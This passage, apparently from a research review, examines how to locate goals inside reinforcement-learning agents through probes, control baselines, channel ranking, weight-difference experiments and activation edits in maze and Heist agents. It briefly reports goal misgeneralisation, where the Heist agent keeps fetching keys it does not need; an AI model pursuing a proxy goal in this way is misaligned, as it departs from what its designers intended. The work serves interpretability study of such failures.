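The mouse's location was hard to read from the input but easy to read from later layers. This means probe scores don't measure mutual information. Each layer's activations are a function of the image, so no layer can contain more information about the mouse or the cheese than the image does.

Mutual information would also be a poor guide to goals. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a set of vectors. As long as different sentences get different vectors, the vectors carry as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Likewise, if an untrained network gives different activations for every maze, each of its layers carries all 8 bits about the cheese, so it would score as highly on mutual information as the trained network.

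What a probe measures is how much information a limited reader can get out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They start with a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the best average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

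Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true location y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase V-information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the computation creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

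An invented network with two units shows the same thing. Each unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the cheese is on the right exactly when the two agree. Together the units determine the side, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two units, the product is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. A linear probe can then read the side perfectly, so usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

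The full-image probe fits this definition almost exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that when V consists of linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the coordinate. A convolutional probe's accuracy doesn't convert directly to usable information, but its log loss does. With balanced classes the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 minus the average log loss in bits. A measured R² can be negative, even though usable information can't, because the probe is fitted on one set of mazes and scored on another.

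The definition doesn't specify which predictors to allow. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a closer estimate of mutual information. That is sound advice for estimating mutual information, but a researcher looking for a goal wants to know what later parts of the network can easily pick up. Linear probes are a reasonable, if rough, choice for this because each layer begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations.

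### Comparing scores with controls

To interpret a probe score of 0.8, we need to know what the same probe would score if the layer or channel held no information about the goal. Three kinds of control provide different versions of this baseline.

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels, so that each maze gets the cheese location from another maze. If a probe still scores above chance, that comes from luck or a flaw in the experiment. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten shuffles per task. On one task where guessing gives 50%, the probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while those with the real labels scored almost 100%.

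A second control measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The label is unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. The results below are for predicting parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A probe with a hidden layer is more powerful than a linear one.

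| Probe | Real accuracy | Random-label accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The more powerful probe gains a tenth of a point in accuracy and loses most of its selectivity. The comparison between layers matters more for locating goals. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy but the second has clearly higher selectivity, so which layer seems to hold the information depends on whether the researcher subtracts accuracy on the control task.

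For mazes, one could give each possible cheese square an arbitrary number and train a full-image probe to predict that number instead of the square's column. A probe that predicted both equally well would be memorising the answer for each square. If it predicted the true column far better, the activations would have to be arranged in a way that reflects the maze.

Neither of these controls shows what training contributed. That requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to build useful molecules step by step. The probes could read chemical properties from its activations, but they could read every property almost as well from an untrained copy, with scores within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for the untrained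 one. Only the trained network could build good molecules, so training had changed something that these probes did not detect.

Linear probes do so well on untrained networks because a wide layer provides many random functions of the input to combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which two hidden coordinates passed through a fixed set of random functions and then through an untrained network. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The middle layer of the maze network has 32,768 activations, and a weighted sum of that many random functions of the picture can approximate almost any smooth property of it, given enough training examples.

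Kutluozen and colleagues suggest reversing the probe to predict the activations from the coordinates, which measures how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain. In networks 1,024 units wide, this share was about 0.2 without training and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probe scores were the same. In a maze network the share would be small even after training, because the walls also vary, but one could compare the cheese's share in the cheese network with its share in the top-right network.

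The first maze experiment meets these standards fairly well. The cheese network's scores beat those of an untrained network and of a network trained for something else. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one untrained network, so we don't know how much scores vary between sets of random weights.

### Why finding channels needs a score for each channel

A footnote in *High level interpretability* mentions that the method could support "automated discovery of cheese channels", but Colognese and Jose do not report trying this. The footnote also mentions scoring individual layers, which would not be enough to find these channels. A layer's score comes from a probe that reads all 128 channels together, so it could be high because one channel marks the cheese clearly or because fifty channels each mark it faintly.

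It is tempting to train one probe on the whole layer and pick the channels with the largest weights. But a probe can give a large weight to a channel that contains no information about the cheese, a problem that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces to a result from 2014. Suppose, in an invented example, that one channel equals the cheese signal plus some interference from the walls, and a second channel contains only the interference. The best probe subtracts the second from the first:

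cheese signal = 1 × (first channel) − 1 × (second channel)

Both weights have the same size, although the second channel alone is useless for finding the cheese. In its own experiments, *Pretty Linear Liars* found that ordinary linear probes could predict their target while pointing in directions that did not affect the network's output as expected. Probes with a penalty on large weights did much better when the researchers chose the penalty's size by testing interventions rather than by measuring accuracy.

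Scoring each channel by itself avoids the problem of misleading weights. MacDiarmid's full-image probes already work on a single channel. Channels that look like a map with the cheese marked on it can be scored more simply, without fitted weights, by checking whether the highest value in the channel's grid falls on the cheese.

### A ranking procedure for 128 channels

The missing run could go as follows. All the results in this example are invented.

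**Score.** The score for each of the chosen layer's 128 channels is its number of hits when the network runs on 1,000 new mazes. A hit means the channel's highest value is within one cell of the cheese, including diagonally, after converting the cheese's position from the 25-by-25 maze to the 16-by-16 grid. Some channels may mark the cheese with a low value instead, so a separate set of mazes, run beforehand, determines whether to look for each channel's peak or its trough.

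Each channel's hit rate needs to be compared with chance. The target area is a 3-by-3 block, so a random guess lands in it with probability 9/256, or about 3.5% (slightly less at the edges of the grid, where part of the block is missing). A channel with no information should therefore get about 35 hits in 1,000 mazes, but some will get more by luck. Among 128 uninformative channels, about six would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

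*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The simplest correction for testing 128 channels is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 128. A channel then needs at least 57 hits, or 5.7%, to pass.

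Chance is too low a baseline, however, because random filters can also respond to cheese. The same paper recommends comparing results with those from networks with random weights, so the procedure should score every channel in several untrained networks and record the best score, say 22%. It should also repeat the scoring with a gem in place of the cheese, to identify channels that respond to any small object.

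**Rank.** Sort the channels by hit rate and keep those that pass every check.

| Channel | Hits on cheese | Hits on gem | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 6% | keep |
| B | 64% | 61% | drop, since it marks any object |
| C | 37% | 5% | keep |
| D | 18% | 4% | drop, since untrained channels reach 22% |
| E | 4% | 3% | drop, since it is no better than chance |

Suppose that 14 of the 128 channels survive.

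**Resample.** The procedure so far shows only that one can read the cheese's location from these 14 channels. Repeating Mini and colleagues' test, which measures how often resampling changes the most likely move, can show whether the network uses that information. This time the test resamples all 14 channels, in mazes not used in the ranking. Running it again on random sets of 14 other channels with activations of similar size checks that the effect isn't just a strong general influence on behaviour.

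| Channels replaced | Move changes, cheese in the same place | Move changes, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 top-ranked | 10% | 42% |
| 14 others of similar size | 9% | 11% |

This pattern would mean that the network uses the location stored in the 14 channels. If the first row had been 10% and 11%, the channels would resemble unit A in the corridor example, where the location is easy to read but has no influence on the move. A better test would count how often the new move leads towards the copied cheese position, using only mazes where that position is an open square, because a move could also change just because copying disrupted the network.

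Resampling is safer here than setting channels to zero. In the July 2023 follow-up, one channel in the last convolutional layer had values ranging from about 20 to 55. Setting it to zero would give later layers an input they had never received, so any change in behaviour would be hard to interpret.

Resampling every channel individually instead of ranking them would take about 25,600 runs with 200 mazes, which is not many for a network with only 3.5 million weights. But testing channels one at a time could miss a whole group that holds copies of the same information, like units B and C in the corridor example. The ranking finds these copies because it scores each channel whether or not others duplicate it, although it doesn't show how many of them the network needs.

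The ranking would still miss two kinds of channel. Some may carry part of the cheese's location without a visible peak. Others, like channel 121, may respond to the cheese's location with high total activation around the mouse. For the second kind, the follow-up describes how to extend its comparison of two mazes to the whole network without labels for the cheese's position. The method divides each activation's difference between the two mazes by how much that activation normally varies across random mazes. Large ratios point to parts of the network that respond to the route.

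The 5×5 network would be the obvious first test, because people have already picked out eleven channels in it by hand. A program that found most of the eleven would do as well as a careful human observer. Any additional channels would be more interesting, because editing the eleven attracted the mouse less strongly than real cheese did. If editing the new channels as well narrowed that gap, the program would have found part of the cheese-seeking mechanism that people missed.

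## Searching the weights for the goal

The probes in *High level interpretability* read activations, so they can miss anything a network keeps in its weights, perhaps including whatever makes it approach cheese. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, beliefs and desires active at a given moment would be in the activations, while standing ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights. Two attempts to find goals in the weights failed, but neither shows that the goals aren't there.

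### Retraining an agent on a second reward

Earlier in 2023, before the work on probes with Colognese, Jose tried to change an agent's goal and see which weights moved. Jose trained an agent on one reward, A, for long enough that it should have known its environment well, then trained it on a different reward, B, in the same environment. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights after each stage, the change is

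Δ = θ_B − θ_A

In the second stage, an agent that already understands its environment should mainly need to learn what to aim for, so Δ might reflect the new objective.

To test this, Jose subtracted the change from the weights that the agent had before the second stage:

θ* = θ_A − Δ

If adding Δ makes the agent seek reward B, subtracting it might make the agent avoid B. The subtraction also damages the agent's general competence, so Jose briefly retrained the edited agent on reward A before looking for signs of avoidance, and found none.

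Jose concluded that the test had wrongly assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses the goal. In an invented example, an agent's attraction to a gem is the product of two weights in successive layers. After training on cheese, both weights are 0.1, so the attraction is 0.01. Training on the gem raises both weights to 2 and the attraction to 4. Each weight has increased by 1.9, and subtracting that increase from 0.1 gives −1.8. The product of the two new weights is 3.24, so the agent is still drawn to the gem almost as strongly as after gem training.

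Another problem is that Δ can be treated as the objective only if the agent works out its actions afresh from its objective and its knowledge of the world. If it has instead learned rules for acting, such as "go up here", retraining changes those rules too. Retraining can also change the agent's model of the world. The cheese-seeking maze network held little readable information about gems, so training it to seek gems would probably create a gem detector, and Δ would contain that detector along with any change of goal. Jose adds that the agent may learn to represent parts of the world in more detail, or stumble on a new way of reasoning.

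The test was rough. Jose gives no figures and admits that the two rewards could have been less related. Training in the final stage may also have removed a weak aversion to B.

### Subtracting skills from a robot

Differences like Δ have since become a common tool. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the term "task vector" for a fine-tuned model's weights minus its pretrained weights, and showed that adding or negating these vectors can change a model's behavior.

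In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the modern experiment most similar to Jose's test, on robot control. They started with a model that had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they took an expert model fine-tuned on that skill alone and subtracted its weight change from the ten-skill model. For five skills, success on the target fell to 15% or less, while the other skills kept on average about 58% of their usual success rate. The subtraction failed to suppress three other skills, and for the remaining two, success collapsed on every other skill as well as the target. In an earlier test on four skills, a random change of the same size reduced success on the target by only 25%, so the direction of the change matters.

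This is better than Jose's result, but the test is also easier, because the robot only had to lose the skill of opening the drawer, whereas Jose wanted an agent that actively avoids its former target. The subtraction also didn't show where in the network the skill was. When Wang and colleagues restricted the subtraction to one band of layers, the robot kept an average of 91% of its success on the target. They note that these partial edits were also smaller, so the result doesn't prove that the skill is spread across layers.

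### Averaging over many second rewards

To separate the objective from everything else that changes, Jose proposed retraining many copies of the first agent, each on a different second reward, and averaging the changes. If the rewards are unrelated enough, changes that have nothing to do with the objective might cancel out. Jose didn't test this.

It helps to write out what such an average would contain. Let the change for reward *i* be

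Δᵢ = c + gᵢ + eᵢ

where c is common to every retraining, gᵢ is the new goal and eᵢ is everything else specific to that reward. If the rewards are unrelated, the eᵢ average out as Jose hoped, but so do the gᵢ. That leaves c, which could include the loss of the old goal and would therefore be worth having. It would also include whatever extra training does to any network. To remove some of that, one could train more copies on reward A for the same length of time and subtract their average change.

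Subtracting the average should work better than keeping it for finding the new goals. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this from image models in *The Reference Matters*. They trained classifiers to predict, from a single layer's weights, which classes of image a fine-tuned model had learned. For one family of models with a common pretrained ancestor, the best earlier method was 91.09% accurate on the raw weights. Subtracting the ancestor's weights raised accuracy to 96.82%, and subtracting a learned reference instead, which started as the average of the fine-tuned models, raised it to 97.33%. The gains were smaller for some other families. These models recognise images and don't pursue goals, but the result supports Jose's basic idea that a weight change measured from a shared starting point contains readable information about what the network was trained to do.

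### A thousand networks and two tasks

Networks with different starting points are harder to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks to give reliable results, neither type of classifier did better than chance.

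Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. They attribute this to multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two mice may both seek cheese through entirely different brain mechanisms, and even one mouse may have several. A classifier would then have no common signature of cheese-seeking to learn.

Much of their paper criticises attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. Their example of an attempt to detect it inside a model is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems. In small artificial environments, Xu and Rivera gave the classifiers the agent's policy or hand-made features of it, such as how many states the agent could reach. They used policies again in a taxi game, and for language models they used activations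 from copies of LLaMA-2-7B. None of the classifiers used raw weights. Some of the LLaMA copies had been fine-tuned with feedback on every token, and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for training that produces goal-directed agents. The classifier was more than 70% accurate at recognising models trained with dense feedback, and it could also separate the kinds of training on a dataset it had not been trained on.

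This is weak evidence about goals, for reasons mostly unrelated to multiple realisability. The classifier distinguishes kinds of training rather than goals, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it may be picking up quirks of their fine-tuning. When they altered policies in the taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the goal-directedness ratings hardly changed.

### Why the classifier may have failed

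Each of Rajcic and Søgaard's two tasks required a network to separate two clouds of points drawn from a pair of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The tasks used different pairs, and a straight boundary could separate the clouds in both. The description doesn't specify whether every network trained on a task saw the same pair. If each network got a fresh pair, the networks trained on "task 1" had nothing in common, and chance performance was guaranteed.

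If the pairs were instead fixed, a single-layer network would learn weights that point roughly from one cloud to the other. These weights would be similar in every network trained on that task, so a linear classifier should easily tell the tasks apart unless they needed almost the same boundary. The failure is therefore easier to understand if the networks had hidden layers, but the description also doesn't specify whether they did.

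Hidden layers make raw weights much harder to compare. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Networks that start from different random weights generally end up with their units in different orders, so the 57th weight in one has a different function from the 57th in another. Rajcic and Søgaard don't mention aligning the units first.

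The signs of the weights also cause trouble. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight *a* and an outgoing weight *b*, so its output is *a* × *b* × input. Task 1 needs an output of 6 × input, and task 2 needs −6 × input. Then (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve task 1, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve task 2. The task depends on whether the two signs agree, so neither weight reveals it alone. A linear probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than output 50% each time, as in the earlier example where the cheese's side depended on the product of two units. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply the weights, but in a larger network it would have to learn which ones to multiply, using at most 1,000 examples.

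*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) shows how much the order of the units matters. Its experiments used small networks that each encoded one picture and started from a different random seed. Classifiers then had to tell from a network's weights alone which of ten kinds of picture it encoded.

| Classifier | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on raw weights | 17.55% | 19.91% |
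| Same, after aligning the hidden units | 58.98% | 47.79% |
| Network designed to ignore the order of units | 85.71% | 67.06% |

An experimenter who stopped after the first row might have decided that the weights barely encode the picture.

Classifiers can sometimes identify what a network was trained to do from its raw weights. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) describes thousands of networks trained to imitate simple machines. Without any alignment, classifiers could tell which of five machines a network was imitating with 87% to 100% accuracy. With 100 more complicated machines, where guessing would be right 1% of the time, accuracy ranged from 3% for a decision tree to 46% for a neural network. The failure of Rajcic and Søgaard's two classifiers is therefore weak evidence about what a third would find. They acknowledge that the type of classifier might be to blame, but they think the failure of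 both the linear and the non-linear one suggests a deeper cause.

### One network at a time

The weights in Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment must contain information about the task, because they determine everything the network does. One could load each set of weights, run the network on points from both tasks, and see which task it gets right. This would identify the task almost every time, unless the two tasks have nearly the same solution. Yet the experiment's two classifiers could extract none of this information from the weights.

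The experiment provides even less evidence about activations within a single network. Reordered units don't affect a probe trained and tested on the same network, since channel 55 is in the same place in every maze. If the maze network were retrained from a different random start, the cheese might show up in channel 12 instead. A probe trained on channel 55 would then fail on the new network, even though both networks would have a channel that tracks the cheese. Editing channel 55 also redirected the mouse, and a failure to classify other networks' weights doesn't change that result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise recovered the approximate location of a goal from the activations of one model.

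Rajcic and Søgaard's appeal to multiple realisability is more convincing as a warning that findings from one network may not apply to another. A detector that recognises cheese-seeking in one set of networks may miss it in the next, even if it can handle reordered units. *Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) points out that training can produce different weights for the same function in ways that reordering doesn't explain. This matters for safety because the network we most want to check is usually a new one whose goal we don't know, and locating the goal in earlier networks may not help researchers find it there. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit and apply the measures in suitable settings.

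### Goals that lie partly outside the agent

Their other argument comes from externalism, the philosophical view that the content of a mental state can depend on things outside the mind. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. In both cases, looking inside the agent wouldn't reveal the whole goal.

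Whether "it seeks cheese" is a good description of the mouse depends on what we want to know. If every yellow thing in its world is cheese, the description fairly captures what the mouse does. But if someone puts a banana in the maze, the mouse will go to the banana, and a researcher who had found the yellow-detector would have predicted this. The same is true of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line, which then mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. The internal record is an incomplete description of the training goal, but we need it to predict behaviour in a new environment.

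Externalism causes more difficulty when the agent has to look up its goal. Jose also considered that a network might store a pointer to something in its environment instead of the objective itself. For example, if an agent were trained to fetch whatever object is written on a card, its weights would contain a procedure for reading the card, but searching them would not reveal that the card says "gem". After the agent reads the card, the word must affect its activations in order to affect its behavior. A researcher could therefore change the card and see which activations change.

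Philosophers who accept externalism don't generally treat it as a reason to stop examining a network's internals. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses externalist theories of meaning to build methods for interpreting AI systems, and Chalmers counts relevant facts about the environment among the evidence for a system's goals. For the yellow-seeking mouse, that means recording what was yellow during training as well as finding the part of the network that responds to it.

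## An agent with several goals that share the same channels

The maze agents described so far each looked for one object. An agent that has to fetch several objects in turn must also track which comes next, and it might have a separate channel for each target. In 2026, a master's project at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, applied the methods of Mini and colleagues to an agent with four kinds of target. The project found shared channels in the later convolutional layers, which responded to every target but at different strengths.

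### Keys, locks and a gem

The game is Heist, from the same Procgen set as the cheese maze. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a maze with a gem hidden behind coloured locks, and keys scattered around the level. The top right corner of the screen shows which keys the player holds. In the Cape Town project, a level had up to three keys, and the agent had to collect them in the order blue, green, red. The game gives points only for stealing the gem, as *EnvGen* (2024) notes, so keys are useful only for opening locks.

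The trained agent went for keys even in test mazes without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem. It collected the blue key first about 93% of the time in these mazes. The researchers had planned to study how the agent weighs its targets, but they mostly found a fixed order. This looks like a mild case of goal misgeneralisation, since fetching the blue key was the first step towards the gem in every training level that had a blue key.

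The network has five convolutional layers instead of the 15 in the cheese network, followed by three fully connected layers. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, simplifying a larger network to make it easier to interpret. In that design, the first convolutional layer (1a) has 16 channels and the other four (2a, 2b, 3a and 4a) have 32 each. The Heist agent trained for about 800 million steps and reached an average reward of 9.99. It needed an unlimited supply of new levels because a network this small failed to learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred.

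### One pattern at four strengths

To compare the targets, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and an object at the end of one arm, and let the agent make a single trip. At every step they ran the network on four versions of the picture, which differed only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They then averaged each channel's activations over its grid, which gave four curves per channel.

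The four curves rose and fell together but at different heights. Their average correlation was 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. Correlation measures how closely the shapes of two curves match and ignores a constant gap between them. The researchers conclude that the network distinguishes its targets by how strongly a channel responds, rather than by which channel responds.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the four pictures at each step share the same walls and agent position, so most changes over time are common to all of them. Even a channel that responded only to blue keys would give nearly parallel curves. Suppose such a channel adds 6.4 at one position of an 8-by-8 grid whenever the object is a blue key. Its average is then 0.1 higher for blue at every step, and the correlation between any two of its curves is still 1.

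The heights of the curves are more informative. A blue-key channel would have one curve apart and three overlapping, while a shared channel would have curves at four different heights. The published curves do have different heights, but the researchers picked those channels because they differed most between objects. A fifth picture with no object would show how much of the correlation comes from the walls and the agent.

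Coding by strength has a precedent. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to memorise a sequence of symbols and repeat it, then tried to replace single symbols in the network's memory. In networks with 48 or 64 units, edits that assumed each position in the sequence had its own set of directions never worked, while edits that assumed each position was stored at its own scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the edits based on separate directions always worked. Networks may therefore code by strength only when they are short of space, in which case a full-sized Heist network might give each key its own channels.

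Lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Hilton and colleagues trained their five-layer network on CoinRun and found features in layer 2b that were close to single channels, each responding to one kind of object. When they edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. A network of this size can therefore have dedicated channels that affect behaviour. However, Hilton and colleagues found such features much harder to identify in the other layers, and the Heist study's published scores leave out layer 2b.

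Strength coding can also defeat a simple probe. Suppose, in an invented example, that a channel has the value 1 for a red key, 2 for a green key and 3 for a blue key. A linear probe that answers "is it green?" applies one threshold, so it can separate high values from low ones but can't pick out the middle. A linear probe that chooses among all three colours can succeed. If x is the channel's value, it can give the colours these scores and choose the highest:

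red: x − 0.5  green: 2x − 2  blue: 3x − 4.5

At x = 2 the scores are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the probe picks green. A researcher who trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each target might conclude that the network has no information about green keys.

This departs slightly from what researchers usually assume. Barez and colleagues define the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the activations, and that one can detect the concept by how far the activations extend along it. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In the invented channel, all three keys lie along the same direction and differ only in their distance along it.

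### From the current target to the next move

The researchers also trained linear probes on whole layers to predict which object the agent was currently pursuing and which direction it should move.

| Layer | Current target | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
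| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers determine which object to pursue and the fully connected layers turn that into a move. The accuracies support the first stage more clearly than the second. After layer 3a, accuracy in reading the target falls from 99.3% to 76.8%. But the direction can already be read with 63.6% accuracy in layer 3a, and the later peak is less than four points higher.

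The target scores have a simpler explanation than a stored goal. The agent nearly always collects the objects in the same order, so its current target follows from which keys are left in the maze. A probe could therefore predict the target by detecting the remaining keys, without using any of the information the network uses to choose. Scores from an untrained network would help test this, as they did for the cheese. A better test would use the roughly 7% of runs in mazes without locks where the agent doesn't start with the blue key. If the probe still predicted "blue" in those runs, it would be detecting the contents of the maze rather than the agent's choice.

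The collapse in the last row probably means that the probe itself failed, unless "direction" meant something quite different from the agent's own move. If the final layer contains the scores for the actions, a linear probe on it should predict the agent's move very well. The researchers instead attribute the collapse to compression, since the final layer produces the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

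### A first layer that scores below its own channels

Similarly, layer 1a as a whole scored 20.0% on the current target, below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common targets. Yet the researchers found single channels in it with over 90% accuracy: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. They suggest that layer 1a detects the objects in separate channels, and that layer 2a then combines this information into a form that a linear probe can decode.

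That can't be right for a linear probe with access to every channel. It could put all its weight on the best channel and do at least as well as that channel on the same task. It could also combine channels. Suppose that, in levels that start with all three keys, one channel shows perfectly whether the blue key is still in the maze and another does the same for the red key. A linear probe could predict "blue" when both keys are there, "green" when the blue key is gone but the red key is still there, and "gem" when both are gone. If the four targets are equally common, it would be right 75% of the time.

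So the two figures must come from different inputs, different tasks or different training. The inputs could differ because a whole-layer probe may read every position in every channel, while a single-channel test might use only the channel's average or highest value. For 16 channels of 64 by 64 positions, the whole-layer probe would read 65,536 numbers, so it could memorise its training examples, like the full-image probe on the cheese network.

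The tasks may also differ. "Over 90% on blue keys" could be the accuracy on a yes-or-no question, which has a much higher baseline than a choice among four targets. It could also be the accuracy on blue examples alone, where a detector that always outputs "blue" scores 100%.

The most likely explanation for a score at or below chance seems to be failed training. If a probe's inputs are badly scaled or its penalty on large weights is too strong, it can get stuck and may give the same answer nearly every time. Comparing its accuracy on training examples and new ones would help to settle this, since high training accuracy would indicate memorisation and low training accuracy would indicate that the probe never learned the task. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports the more usual pattern in another game-playing network, where linear probes on all channels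 scored about the same as the best single-channel probes.

### Changing the target with one number

If strength identifies the target, then making every activation stronger or weaker might change it. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object at a random position in each arm. They added the same number to every activation in a layer and recorded which object the agent collected first.

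In layer 4a, adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of runs, whereas before it had collected the blue key first in 93%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs. The agent could still find its way around, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. In layer 2a, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of runs. Offsets in the later layers rarely sent the agent to the gem (3% of runs for layer 4a and 12% for layer 2a), but an offset in layer 1a did so in 50%.

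This is much more precise than the cheese vector, and it is not easy to control an agent with several targets precisely. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar attempt in an open-ended environment. The attempt failed to find a general goal-seeking mechanism to redirect. It found only reflexes for particular goals, which could be partly redirected.

The offset doesn't show that the network stores its target on a single scale, however. Consider what happens when the next layer takes weighted sums of the shifted activations. With incoming weights wᵢ, activations aᵢ and an offset c,

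sum of wᵢ × (aᵢ + c) = sum of wᵢ × aᵢ + c × (sum of wᵢ)

Adding one number c to every channel of a layer shifts the channels of the next layer by different amounts. A channel with incoming weights 0.5 and −0.2 goes up by 0.3c, and a channel with weights 0.1 and −0.6 goes down by 0.5c. The sweep tried many values of c, and nobody could predict beforehand which value would select which key. The red key needed a negative offset in layer 4a and a positive one in layer 2a, which is hard to reconcile with a simple scale.

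It's also unclear whether the offset changes the agent's goal or what it detects in the maze. The agent normally heads for the green key once it has the blue one, so an edit that hid the blue key from later layers would also send it to the green key, just as subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. The researchers' explanation is similar: they suggest that the offset imitates a later stage of the game.

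### Marking the places still to visit

That explanation comes from following the channels over whole episodes. Average activations jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of layer 4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Plots of the channel show strongly negative regions along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the region around it went to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating.

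To test this, they set activations to zero in chosen regions without changing the maze, so the agent could still walk anywhere. When they zeroed three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth in every trial, even when that arm held the green key rather than the blue one. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever was in them.

They also looked for a smaller set of channels with the same effect. They used backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and drops them one at a time as long as the effect remains. This left 13 of the 32 channels, which were enough to keep the agent out of the zeroed regions every time. Removing a single channel from the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Other channels may matter too, because when two channels hold the same information, elimination can drop either one, so a different order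 of removal could give a different set.

The zeroing experiments are the study's best causal evidence. The researchers say the negative values both mark places of interest and suppress future targets until their turn comes. If the values suppressed targets, setting them to zero should release those targets and attract the agent. Zeroing them kept the agent away, so the negative values look more like markers. But marking everywhere the agent still has to go doesn't explain why it goes to the blue key first. The experiment with shuffled objects shows this more clearly, because the zeroed regions repelled the agent regardless of which object they contained.

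The negative values may not affect behaviour. In Hilton and colleagues' design, every layer except the last replaces negative sums with zero before passing them on. If the Heist network does the same, −12.6 and −0.8 both reach the next layer as zero, and zeroing a region can change behaviour only by erasing its positive values. The published summary doesn't specify whether the researchers read and edited the activations before or after this step. They could test whether the negative values matter by zeroing only those and seeing whether the agent still stays away.

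### Do the channels mix several features?

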